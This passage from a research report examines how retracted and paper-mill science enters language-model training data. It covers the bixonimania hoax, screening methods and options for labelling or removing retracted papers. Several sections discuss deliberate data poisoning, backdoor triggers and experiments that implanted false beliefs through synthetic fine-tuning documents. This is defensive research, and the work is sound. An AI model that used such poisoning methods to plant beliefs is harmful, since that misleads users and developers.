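Osmanovic Thunström attributes the result mainly to training. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she describes designing the hoax around Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use as training data. She also mentions that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time.

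The dates fit retrieval much better than training. The first blog post appeared about six weeks before the end of April, and the first preprint only four days before. For a model to answer from its weights, a crawler would have had to collect these pages and a developer would have had to process them, then train, test and release the model. That normally takes many months, while a search engine can pick up a new page within hours. Copilot was part of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* also lists Perplexity's AI search engine among the products that treated the disease as real.

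The small number of documents also suggests retrieval, since one retrieved page can be enough to influence an answer. A handful of pages is far fewer than the 100 that failed to implant a trigger, although the two cases are only loosely comparable.

The chatbots may also have made up some of the answers, since a model can produce a plausible definition for a word that wasn't in its training data. That wouldn't easily explain an answer in which the chatbot supplied the name "bixonimania" in response to a description of symptoms.

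The effect of competing text is clear in these conversations. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens and blue light. When a question used the name, the chatbots had only the hoax to draw on.

By 2026, the dates are little help in identifying where a model learned about bixonimania. Models with later training cutoffs could have learned about it from their training data or from a search. According to Tangermann, ChatGPT described the condition in March 2026 as probably made up and then, a few days later, as real. The weights of a model in use don't normally change from day to day, so different search results or ordinary variation between answers are more likely causes than new training. A tester could turn search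 off and compare a model with a training cutoff before March 2024 to one with a cutoff after it. If only the later model recognised the disease, that would be good evidence that it had learned about it in training.

The hoax also spread into a journal, *Cureus*. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, November 2024) reported on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. It described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of that condition and cited one of the preprints. *Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it. According to the retraction notice, the article contained three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and the editors had lost confidence in the work. The authors disagreed with the decision.

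Bixonimania mixes the two categories. Osmanovic Thunström planted the preprints to see how models would respond, which comes close to data poisoning. However, she marked them as fake and wanted to expose a weakness, not exploit it. If the chatbots found the preprints by searching, their answers in April 2024 did not involve training data. Banchhor and colleagues were not running a test, so when their sentence enters a training corpus, it is accidental contamination. For 16 months, anyone who filtered retracted papers out of a corpus would have kept the sentence.

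*Nature* and other outlets covered the bixonimania hoax in 2026, and several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. Future models will be trained on many pages that describe the disease as invented. Few retracted papers get that much public correction, and undetected paper-mill papers get none.

### Whether to call it poisoning

There are good reasons to call both accidental contamination and deliberate attacks "poisoning". A sentence has the same effect on training whatever the writer's motive, and a patient who follows bad advice suffers the same harm. Some defences are also the same, such as recording where each document came from and testing the model on specific claims. Outside computing, "poisoning" does not imply intent, since people get food poisoning by accident. Much accidental contamination also begins with deliberate fraud, even if the fraud was meant to deceive an employer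 or a journal. Finally, a strong word may persuade developers to spend money on a problem they would otherwise ignore.

In computer security, "poisoning" implies an attacker, and research on it depends on that assumption. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can change a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants the changes to stay hidden. Results obtained this way describe what a skilled attacker could do. Applying them to retracted papers encourages people to quote "250 documents" or "0.001%" as if these figures measured the harm that bad science causes.

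The distinction also affects how a developer should respond. An attacker who learns how a filter works can rewrite the text to get past it. Paper mills adapt to journals' checks because they lose business when a journal rejects their papers. They have much less reason to care whether an AI developer excludes those papers from a corpus, so a filter for them should stay useful for longer. Searching for strange trigger strings will not detect fabricated trials or honest mistakes, but developers can use retraction notices to find accidental contamination. No similar list identifies the documents in a hidden attack.

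Calling retracted papers poison is also unfair to researchers who made an honest error and reported it themselves, because the term implies intent. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, a framework for health communication, similarly distinguishes the "passive reproduction of misleading content" from intentional manipulation.

On balance, it is better to keep "data poisoning" for deliberate acts. AI researchers often use "contamination" to mean that a benchmark's questions have leaked into the training data, so "accidental contamination by unsound papers" is clearer at first mention. When the intent is unknown, a developer can record the document, the claim and how it reached the model, without saying whether the act was deliberate. Most of the work of removing or labelling the document is the same in either case.

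## Screening for unsound papers that have not been retracted

A retraction list contains only papers that somebody has already caught. To find other unsound papers, a developer has to look for indirect signs, such as garbled technical terms, a reused image or a citation to a retracted paper. Every screen also flags some sound papers, because they sometimes show the same signs.

### How many flags are correct

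Suppose that 2% of papers are unsound, and that a screen catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 10,000 papers, it will flag 160 of the 200 unsound papers and 490 of the 9,800 sound ones. Only 160 of the 650 flags, about one in four, are correct. In general,

share of flags that are correct = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the share of papers that are unsound, s is the share of unsound papers that the screen catches, and f is the share of sound papers that it wrongly flags.

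The same screen looks far better in a field with heavy paper-mill activity:

| Unsound papers in the field | Correct flags per 10,000 papers | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 40% | 3,200 | 300 | 91% |

When unsound papers are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more of them. If 2% of papers are unsound and a screen wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, only 29% of the papers it flags will be unsound, even if it catches every unsound paper. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1%, without catching any more unsound papers, would raise that share to 62%.

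### Tortured phrases

The paraphrasing software that some mills use also rewrites technical terms, such as changing "artificial neural network" to "fake neural organization". Researchers call the results tortured phrases. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) points out that these phrases don't come from authors writing in a second language, because no human author would replace a standard term in this way.

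The Problematic Paper Screener, a public tool by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac and colleagues, searches the literature for known tortured phrases and lists the papers that contain them for people to assess. In 2022, it used 276 phrases and had found 1,694 papers (*The 'Problematic Paper Screener' automatically selects suspect publications for post-publication (re)assessment*, 2022). By February 2025, it used 6,545 phrases and had found 18,582 documents (*Unveiling tortured phrases in Humanities and Social Sciences*, 2025). Much of the increase in documents found must come from the longer list of phrases, so it doesn't measure growth in fraud.

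*Tortured phrases* (2021), which first described the problem, asked anyone who builds such a detector to measure both its false alarms and its misses. There seems to be no published figure for either. Papers about tortured phrases are a known source of false alarms because they quote the phrases. Searching an entire corpus takes little compute, but the search works best on full text, and most documents in peS2o are only a title and an abstract.

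Words typical of AI-written text are not a reliable sign that a paper is unsound. In *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2025) tracked words that chatbots overuse. "Underscore" and its variants appeared in 3.6% of PubMed Central's open-access papers in 2022 and in about 20% in 2024. A filter for such words would remove a large part of the recent literature, including work by the many honest researchers who use chatbots to polish their English.

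### Duplicated images

A reused image is a stronger sign that a paper is unsound. The paper may show the same microscope image as the result of two different treatments, or copy an image from an unrelated article. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* (Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this was in 608 studies of treatments for brain injury after bleeding around the brain. The team first inspected a sample of 80 papers by eye, then checked all 608 with Imagetwin, a program that compares each image with the others in the paper and with a database of about 75 million scientific images.

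The researchers classed 250 papers as suspicious and cleared seven after closer checks or contact with authors and editors. The other 243 made up 40% of the field, and 239 of them had image problems. By July 2025, journals had retracted 19 of the 243, so a filter that removed only retracted papers would have kept the other 92%.

People had already judged most of the papers before counting them as suspicious, so seven in 250 is not the software's false alarm rate. Duplication can also be an honest mistake, and journals corrected 55 of the papers without retracting them. Aquarius and colleagues doubt that innocent errors could explain so many cases across so many institutions, but they can't separate error from fraud in each paper. The main obstacle for a developer is that text corpora such as peS2o leave out the figures, so someone would have to go back to the original PDFs.

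### Impossible statistics

The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. In an example from *Tools of the data detective*, 25 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper reports a mean of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so no set of ratings can produce 6.98. The test doesn't work with 100 or more people, because every mean with two decimal places is then possible.

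The program statcheck recalculates p-values from the other statistics printed beside them. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. Measured against manual checks, the program detected 85.3% to 100% of inconsistencies and passed 96.0% to 100% of consistent results, depending on the settings, according to *statcheck*. It reads only results reported in American Psychological Association style and often misses those in tables.

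These accuracy figures are for finding inconsistent numbers, not unsound papers. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* describes a run of statcheck on 39,717 articles, in which the program could check 42% of the articles and found an inconsistency in half of those. Most of the inconsistencies were probably typing or rounding errors. *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses* reports that 12.9% of articles had an error that changed the statistical conclusion, and these articles are more sensible to flag. Neither test will catch someone who invents a complete dataset and analyses it with ordinary software, because the resulting numbers will all agree.

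### Authors and affiliations

Papers with purchased authorship can list coauthors who have never worked together. McIntosh and colleagues used signs of this kind to investigate the Pharmakon network. The network's papers listed a funder that was missing from a standard registry of institutions. They also had unusually many authors, few of them senior, and a graduate student who coauthored all of the papers had 343 recorded peer reviews.

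McIntosh and colleagues started from one suspicious paper and searched for related ones. They give no accuracy figures, and some of the signs would also fit an honest group of young researchers with a small local funder. The method is most useful once an investigator has identified a fake institution, because searching for its name then finds other papers that mention it.

### Citations to retracted papers

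Paper mills often cite their own papers, so a paper that cites retracted work may itself be unsound. The Problematic Paper Screener includes a "Feet of Clay" detector that flags papers that cite retracted work. In November 2026, Mohasel Arjomandi published what appears to be the first test of whether this signal predicts future retractions.

The test used the 10.5 million biomedical papers that had no retraction notice at the end of January 2024. Mohasel Arjomandi counted how many retracted papers each one cited, froze the counts, and then looked up which of the 10.5 million had been retracted by October 2026. Journals retracted 0.035% of the papers that cited no retracted work, 0.27% of those that cited one retracted paper, and 0.83% of those that cited three or four.

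Some of this difference arises because journals often retract many papers at around the same time, and papers in the same journal often cite one another. Among papers from the same journal and year, those that cited retracted work still had about three times the odds of later retraction (odds ratio 2.99, 95% confidence interval 2.73 to 3.27). But citing retracted work is a weak screen for unsound papers. Journals later retracted only 683 of the 218,561 papers that cited retracted work, or about one in 320, and 84% of later retractions were of papers that cited none.

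Ranking papers by their number of retracted references helps only a little. Journals retracted nine of the top 1,000. Many of the 1,000 were review articles, which cite hundreds of papers and are almost never retracted. After seeing the results, Mohasel Arjomandi excluded reviews, which raised the number to 22.

These figures understate how many flagged papers are unsound, because journals never retract most unsound papers and the follow-up lasted less than three years. They also depend on the starting date. Mohasel Arjomandi ranked papers by their journal's past retraction rate. When the test started in September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, 68 of the top 1,000 papers were later retracted, compared with one when it started four months later.

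### Classifiers trained on retracted papers

In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise paper-mill products from their titles and abstracts. Its training examples were 2,202 cancer papers retracted as paper-mill products and 2,202 presumed genuine ones. They expected it to detect the templates that mills reuse. On 6,194 new papers, it caught 87% of the suspected mill papers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the others. In another test, on 551 papers, it also caught 87% but wrongly flagged 4% of the others.

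The researchers then ran the classifier on 2.6 million cancer papers, and it flagged 9.87% of them. They estimate that about 70% of the flags would be correct if 10% of cancer papers come from paper mills. That estimate uses the 4% false alarm rate; with the 1% rate, about 92% of the flags would be correct.

Even 70% may be too high. The presumed genuine papers came mostly from elite journals and from Scandinavian, Finnish and Taiwanese institutions, so they were probably easy to tell apart from mill papers. An ordinary paper in an ordinary journal may look more like a template. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of such papers, false alarms could account for all the flags. They are unlikely to, because the classifier also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which other researchers had found wrong or unverifiable gene sequences or cell lines. Still, the true share of mill papers remains very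 uncertain.

Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, adapted a small open language model to predict retraction for any reason, using 10,000 biomedical papers, about a quarter of them retracted. The model takes the title, the abstract and ratings of the authors, their institutions and the journal, and explains its verdict in writing. They report an average F1 score of 76.2% on five test sets. F1 combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of retracted papers caught), and is high only if both are. Without the ratings, the score fell to 66.5%.

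Journals had retracted between 22% and 39% of the papers in these test sets, a far higher share than in any normal corpus. On the general test set, where the share was 22.4%, the model's F1 score was 68.6%. If its precision and recall were both at that level, it wrongly flagged about 9% of the unretracted papers. At the same error rates, only about 13% of its flags would be correct in a corpus with 2% unsound papers.

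### Asking language models to find errors

Language models can also read a whole paper and look for mistakes. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (Zhang and Abernethy, 2025) tested this on WithdrarXiv-Check, a benchmark of 1,225 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, citing a specific critical error. Five models each read 245 of the papers and listed up to five problems per paper. A model scored a hit if two AI judges agreed that a problem it listed matched the error the authors cited.

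OpenAI's o3 did best, with hits on 48% of the papers when it read PDFs and 51% when it read the source files. With PDFs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had hits on 39% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 11%. On average, the judges accepted as real only about 30% of the problems that o3 listed for a paper. At 6.4 cents per paper, using o3 to check the roughly eight million full-text papers in peS2o v2 would cost about half a million dollars.

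Newer models have done better on similar tests:

- Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 known errors in mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in one reading. Google's tool, which uses the same model but checks each part of a paper separately, found 90%.
- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that none of them found were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure.
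- In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 with a structured prompt found 61% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine learning papers.

Results on WithdrarXiv-Check itself were lower in October 2026. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) tested four AI review systems in *Beyond Imitation*. The systems found the exact error in 2% to 16% of papers, or a similar one in 5% to 26%. The low scores probably reflect the task more than any limit of current models, since these systems write full reviews instead of lists of errors, and the best of them used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025.

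Every paper in WithdrarXiv-Check contains a critical error, so a high hit rate doesn't show how a model would treat a sound paper. Zhang and Abernethy also removed cases that a reader could not detect from the paper alone, including those involving unreliable raw data. A skilful fabrication may contain no visible mistake, so results on the benchmark are weak evidence of how well a model detects fraud.

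Thelwall's follow-up test from April 2026 shows that a model can do badly on ordinary papers. Thelwall gave the three open models from the retraction test the full text of that test's MDPI control papers and asked whether each paper's research methods contained "clear errors", with an instruction to leave out anything the models were unsure about.

| Model | Lowest share of articles with "clear errors" | Highest share |
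|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 58% (*Humanities*) | 86% (*Sustainability*, *Healthcare*) |
| GPT OSS 120B | 58% (*Humanities*) | 95% (*Sustainability*) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% (*Humanities*, *Molecules*) | 100% (*Sustainability*) |

The results depended more on the model than on the journal. Thelwall checked the reported errors in 30 articles by hand and found plausible ones in only two. The other reports were wrong or concerned slips such as a missing decimal point. A developer who removed every paper with a reported error would lose most of the literature.

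The models' finding that most papers contain some mistake may be correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look only for errors that a reader can verify, such as a wrong formula, and found an average of 5.9 per paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Screening would be more useful if it looked for errors whose correction would overturn a paper's main finding. Thelwall's three models are also weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might give fewer false alarms. But when authors tried Google's tool before submitting to two conferences, only 56% at one and 65% at the other rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

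### Who bears the false alarms

Screens can wrongly flag papers from some countries more often than papers from others. The cancer classifier flagged 36% of papers whose first author worked in China and 2% of those from the United States. Much of the gap may be due to real paper-mill activity, but some may come from the way Chinese researchers write English. Scancar and colleagues argue against systematic bias, partly because Chinese papers made up 90% of the mill papers that the classifier missed, compared with 47% of all papers in the validation sets.

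This comparison is weak evidence about bias. Half of the validation papers were suspected mill products, and few of the others seem to have come from China. Chinese authors must therefore have written roughly 90% of the mill papers, so we would expect a 90% share of the misses with or without bias. A proper test would need a large set of ordinary Chinese papers that specialists had judged sound.

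Pub-Guard-LLM has a similar problem with reputation. Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts on papers about similar topics and detected bias against low-reputation journals in 46% of 2,192 test papers. They tried several remedies, including one in which two versions of the model argue for and against the paper and a third decides. This reduced the total number of detected bias cases by 30%, but it also lowered the F1 score from 76.2% to 73.5% and increased bias against less-cited authors and institutions. Another remedy removed 81% of the bias cases but reduced the F1 score to 49.9%.

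An honest author can lose a publication when a journal's screening raises a false alarm. If a sound paper is wrongly removed from a training corpus, its author will probably never hear of it, and the harm falls on the model's users. The cancer classifier flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer and 20% of those on liver cancer, both of which are common in China. If a developer removed all the flagged papers, the model might give worse answers to the patients who most need good ones.

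Publishing a list of flagged papers would harm their authors, because readers would take it as an accusation. Mohasel Arjomandi releases no scores for individual unretracted papers.

### How paper mills adapt

A mill that rewrites text with a chatbot instead of older paraphrasing software will produce few tortured phrases. It can also generate new images, leave out citations to retracted papers and vary its templates. Three journals already use the cancer classifier on new submissions, but people make the final decision. The journals don't tell authors when a paper is flagged, in case the mills learn from it.

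The share of cancer papers that the classifier flagged rose for two decades, peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. Scancar and colleagues suggest that journals may be countering paper mills successfully, that mills may have used AI to switch to new templates, or that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. If the mills have changed their templates, the classifier is catching a smaller share of their papers, and fraud could still be growing.

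Paper mills have little reason to evade an AI developer's filter, but they do adapt to journals' screens, and a developer who borrows one will miss the same papers the journal misses. Papers already in print are easier to screen because the mills can't rewrite them. A detector trained on the templates of 2015 will keep working on papers from that year, but the newest papers need newer detectors and more checking by people.

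### Why a developer can accept more false alarms

A corpus developer can act on weaker evidence than a journal can. A journal can't reject or retract a paper because of a flag that is wrong three times out of four. It has to investigate, and it needs evidence that would stand up if the author objected. A developer who leaves a paper out makes no public judgement about anyone, and losing one sound paper out of millions usually does little damage, since other papers often report the same finding. The developer can also label a doubtful paper instead of deleting it.

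In the example with 2% unsound papers, removing every flagged paper would discard 5% of the sound papers and reduce the unsound share to about 0.4%. The developer would lose about three sound papers for every unsound one removed. This is worthwhile if an unsound paper harms the model more than three times as much as a sound paper helps it. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it surely varies. Removing a false claim about a drug dose could justify losing many sound papers, but removing one about a fossil probably wouldn't.

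If that loss is too high, the developer can require two screens to flag a paper before acting on it. With two independent screens like the one in the example, 84% of the papers flagged by both would be unsound, but requiring both flags would catch only 64% of the unsound papers. Real screens tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller. Requiring agreement matters most for rare diseases and other small subjects, where a few false alarms could remove most of what a model can learn.

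## Removing or labelling papers before training

When a retraction list or a screen flags a paper, the developer can drop the paper, keep it with a label, replace it with its retraction notice, or keep it and add documents that explain the correction. Nobody seems to have compared these four options by training models on retracted papers. Dropping the paper has the best indirect support, because Kandpal and colleagues found that models retrained without some of the documents containing a fact did worse on questions about it.

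### Dropping the paper

Removing retracted papers from training data takes very little effort and loses very little text. PubMed records retractions in its publication type field, which Chen and colleagues used to identify the retracted papers among the 12,192 in their benchmark. Retracted papers make up about 0.031% of the documents in peS2o.

For the same reason, dropping them frees up very little of a model's capacity. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the series by Allen-Zhu and Li, tested models on a mixture with seven junk tokens for every useful one, and their capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20. That is a good reason to remove junk in bulk, but it hardly applies to papers that make up one document in 3,190.

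Removing a retracted paper from the training data doesn't remove its claims if other documents repeat them. McIntosh and Agrawal counted 94 citations of the soy-label paper, and some of the citing works probably repeat its finding. A model trained on those works could learn the finding without learning that it came from a retracted paper.

A model that answers without looking anything up can't warn a user about a famous retracted paper if its training data never mentioned the paper. If the user gives the title and asks whether to rely on it, the model will probably treat the paper as ordinary research. The developer should therefore keep news stories and Wikipedia passages that report the retraction. A filter that deletes every document containing the paper's title would remove them too.

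*Artificial intelligence and retracted science* suggests using retraction notices to decide which papers to exclude, but also notes that some flaws are discovered only after training. Removing a paper after a model has been trained helps only later models.

### Keeping the paper with a label

A developer can label a paper by adding a line such as "Retracted in July 2024 for falsified data" to its text. In principle, the model could then learn both the finding and its status. The label has to be in the text because software often misses a stamp on the page. When Tay gave chatbots a PDF with "RETRACTED" in bold across the page, they often failed to mention it unless Tay asked whether the paper was retracted.

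The position of the label probably also matters. If the label comes only before the title, the model learns to predict the title from the label, but a user who names a paper needs it to predict the label from the title. Putting the label both before and after the title would be safer. Training software also cuts long papers into pieces, so the developer should repeat the label throughout the text.

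### Gracia's test of labels in a prompt

In October 2026, Gracia used EU law to test whether labels help a model choose between an original text and its correction. An official correction to EU law, called a corrigendum, gives the wording that should replace an error. For example, the published text of one law did not require a safety test for plastics in contact with food, and its corrigendum made the test mandatory.

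Gracia showed five models, ranging from 7 billion to 235 billion parameters, the published and corrected passages from 59 serious corrections side by side. Gracia asked which passage was correct and applied, showed each pair in both orders, and collected 1,770 answers in all.

| What the prompt contained | Share of answers choosing the corrected passage |
|---|---:|
| The two passages alone | 53.4% |
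| The passages, the name of the act and the location in it | 53.4% |
| All of that, plus a date and the label "original text" or "corrigendum" | 92.9% |

Without labels, the four larger models mostly chose by position. They picked the second passage 82% to 95% of the time, so they were correct about half the time when each pair appeared in both orders. With labels, these models chose the corrected passage in 99% to 100% of cases, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose it in only 65%.

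The label was in the prompt, next to the passage, so the test doesn't show what a label in training data would do, as Gracia points out. The test was also easy, because the prompt stated that one version came from a corrigendum and the label identified which one. And a corrigendum supplies the right wording, whereas a retraction notice usually only withdraws the wrong result.

A date without a status label seems much less useful. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), two models read current and superseded medical recommendations one at a time, with the dates of the source and the question. Llama marked every outdated document as superseded, but also marked 39 current ones as superseded. Qwen usually answered "uncertain" for the outdated ones.

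Labels also have to be accurate. *Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) trained models to use labels that rate the credibility of each document in the prompt. The smaller model's exact-match scores were an average of 14.4% higher with correct labels than with labels based on a search system's ranking.

### Training with warnings attached

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to a test of retraction labels in training data. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents supporting that claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, and then checked whether the model's answers agreed with the claim.

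In one variation, the researchers put a warning at the top of every document that someone had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. A longer version also listed the false parts. The warnings reduced the models' agreement with absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, however, the models easily recognised them as false.

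Retracted findings are mostly plausible, since they convinced reviewers, so a model may well learn a finding despite a "retracted" label on the paper. But unlike ordinary training, the experiment started with a finished chatbot and repeated each claim in tens of thousands of documents, far more than almost any retracted finding appears in. The chatbot typically began to agree with the false claims only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Nobody knows whether a label works better on a claim that appears in only ten documents.

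Only one variation blocked the false claims completely. Slocum and colleagues turned the material into conversations that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true, then tested the model without that instruction. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective. A developer could try this with retracted papers, but would have to rewrite each one as a conversation.

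They also changed how credible the documents looked by replacing invented people and institutions with well-known ones or removing them, but this made little difference. A label that only makes a paper look less reputable is therefore unlikely to have much effect.

### How a model could learn what a label means

Nothing else in the training data backed up Slocum and colleagues' warnings. A label might work better if other documents regularly contradicted the labelled statements. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model.

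In one experiment, researchers gave famous people made-up aliases and wrote statements linking each alias to a person. Every statement began with one of two labels, each a random string. In the first stage of training, questions and answers about the aliases always agreed with statements that had one label and contradicted those that had the other. In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on new statements, some with each label, but no questions. The model's later answers relied more on the new statements with the reliable label, even though nothing in the second stage showed which label was reliable.

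The effect was small, and the model still absorbed some of the unreliable statements. The effect first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, so it may be larger in current models. On a more direct test, statements with a completely new label had more influence than those with the reliable label, and this result remains unexplained.

If this also applies to retractions, labelling papers "retracted" will have little effect on a model unless the corpus also contains studies that contradict many of them. Such studies exist for some famous retracted papers but not for most paper-mill papers. A developer could perhaps use the well-refuted papers to teach the model what the label means, and so weaken the effect of the obscure labelled papers, but nobody seems to have tried this.

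### Web addresses and quality scores

Developers have had more success with labels that improve training in general. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average benchmark score of a standard model trained on 240 billion.

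That last stage was necessary because a model trained with domains throughout scored 50.3 on average when used without them, compared with 55.7 for the standard model. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) also found that adding web addresses sped up learning. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores helped more than coarse ones.

These gains don't show that a model would discount a retracted paper. When Gao and colleagues replaced the domain names with random strings, the average score stayed the same, so the benefit came from grouping similar documents, not from the meaning of the names. Documents from one website have a common style and subject. Retracted papers come from every field and read much like other papers, so grouping them does little to help a model predict the text that follows.

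More promisingly, putting the address of a trivia website, factmonster.com, before a question raised the model's score on a test of common sense from 54.7% to 60.9%. A developer could similarly label sound papers during training and add that label to every scientific question afterwards. But the developer would have to distinguish sound papers from unsound ones that nobody has retracted.

Labelling every document could also do harm. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues trained small models on artificial languages, with and without labels describing each text's grammar, then tested them without labels. Given the first five tokens of a text, the model trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, compared with 7% and 0% for the models trained with the two most detailed sets of labels.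 Given 25 tokens, those two models did slightly better than the one trained without labels.

Users often ask short questions, so this is a real concern if a developer gives every document a status label. It matters much less if the developer labels only the retracted papers, which are a tiny share of the corpus.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) labels each document with a unique identifier and trains the model to give the identifier along with its answer. Software could then check the source's current status, including any retraction made after training, which a "retracted" label in the training data can't show.

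### Replacing the paper with its retraction notice

Replacing a paper with its retraction notice removes the paper's argument and data but keeps a record that the paper existed and that the journal retracted it. The developer must do a modest amount of extra work to get the text of the notice, link it to the right paper, and exempt it from minimum-length filters like those in peS2o.

The main weakness of a notice is that it may teach the model very little. The model may be able to reproduce the notice but not use it to answer questions, as with the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li included in only one version. The developer can reduce this problem by writing several versions of the notice, some beginning with the paper's title and others with its main claim.

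Notices also tend to name the paper without describing its finding. The soy-label notice, for example, reports major overlap with an earlier article, which would not help a user who asks about soy and taste without naming the paper. In batch retractions, hundreds of notices may use nearly identical wording, so software that removes near-duplicates could keep one and delete the rest.

### Adding documents that explain the correction

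The most ambitious choice is to keep the paper and add documents that describe what it claimed, why the journal retracted it and what better studies found. This is the only one of the four choices that gives the model an answer to replace the retracted finding. If no better answer exists, as with an obscure gene that nobody else has studied, the documents can state only that the evidence is unreliable.

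Generating the text is cheap. Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The main expense is having a specialist check the explanation, which is needed because an error in it would appear in thousands of documents.

Corrections can also teach a model to deny things too readily. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, an open collection of training examples for chatbots. About 250 of its examples show a chatbot rejecting false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. A model trained on the collection learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the examples, or adding others confirming true claims, reduced the problem. A developer who writes documents debunking retracted papers should therefore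 write similar ones confirming sound papers.

Training a model on corrections may also make it bring up their subject too often. After Slocum and colleagues trained a model on claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, it mentioned the drug when a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. Mixing in ordinary web pages made such mentions less frequent, and corrections would be a very small share of a full training corpus.

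### What corpus builders do about retractions

The published filters for open corpora generally don't check for retractions. The filters that Soldaini and Lo list for peS2o cover language, length, publication year and scanning errors. Each peS2o document has six fields, including its date and source, but none for retraction status, so a developer who wanted to label retracted papers would have to get that information elsewhere.

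*Pre-training data selection for biomedical domain adaptation using journal impact metrics* (2024) used PubMed records to remove abstracts that were not in English, had no text or lacked a journal identifier. It did not filter by retraction status, although PubMed records it and using it would have taken only one more condition in the same filter.

*Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (August 2026) describes a pipeline that filters out corrections (errata), along with supplements, duplicates and malformed papers. To select a smaller, higher-quality set, the pipeline also uses a language model to score papers from 1 to 10 for technical soundness, evidence, novelty and writing, and discards those below 8. About 356,000 papers passed. Scoring may remove careless work, but it's a poor substitute for checking whether papers have been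 retracted. GPT-4o mini, for example, gave high ratings to most of the retracted and doubtful papers that Thelwall and colleagues submitted.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have publicly described a filter for retracted papers, but they publish little about their training data and may still use one. OpenAI did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to comment on ChatGPT's use of retracted papers, according to a repost of the article on beSpacific. Publishers that license their archives to AI developers could help by supplying each paper's retraction status and sending updates.

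### Choosing by the reason for retraction

The best choice depends on whether the paper's finding is still reliable and how widely other documents repeat it. *Retraction without Traction*, by Stade and Williams, points out that a paper retracted for missing ethics approval may still report valid findings, unlike one with fabricated data. The recommendations below are judgements based on the indirect evidence above, so developers should test them before relying on them.

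| Reason for retraction | Little-known paper | Widely cited paper |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Replace with the notice | Replace with the notice, reworded several ways, and add documents explaining the correction |
| Honest error that overturns the result | Replace with the notice | Same, with the authors' corrected result if there is one |
| Honest error in one part | Keep, with a label naming the part | Keep with the label and add the correction |
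| Plagiarism | Drop if the original is in the corpus, otherwise keep with a label | Same, and add the notice |
| Duplicate publication | Drop the retracted copy and keep the first | Same, and add the notice |

The table treats fabrication and fatal honest errors almost the same way because they make a finding equally unreliable. The added text should differ between the two so that the model doesn't learn to accuse honest authors of fraud. Unlike the fourth choice, the table calls for removing the original text of widely cited papers with unreliable findings, because Slocum and colleagues' results suggest that warnings may not stop a model from learning a plausible claim. The added documents can describe the claim without presenting the full case for it.

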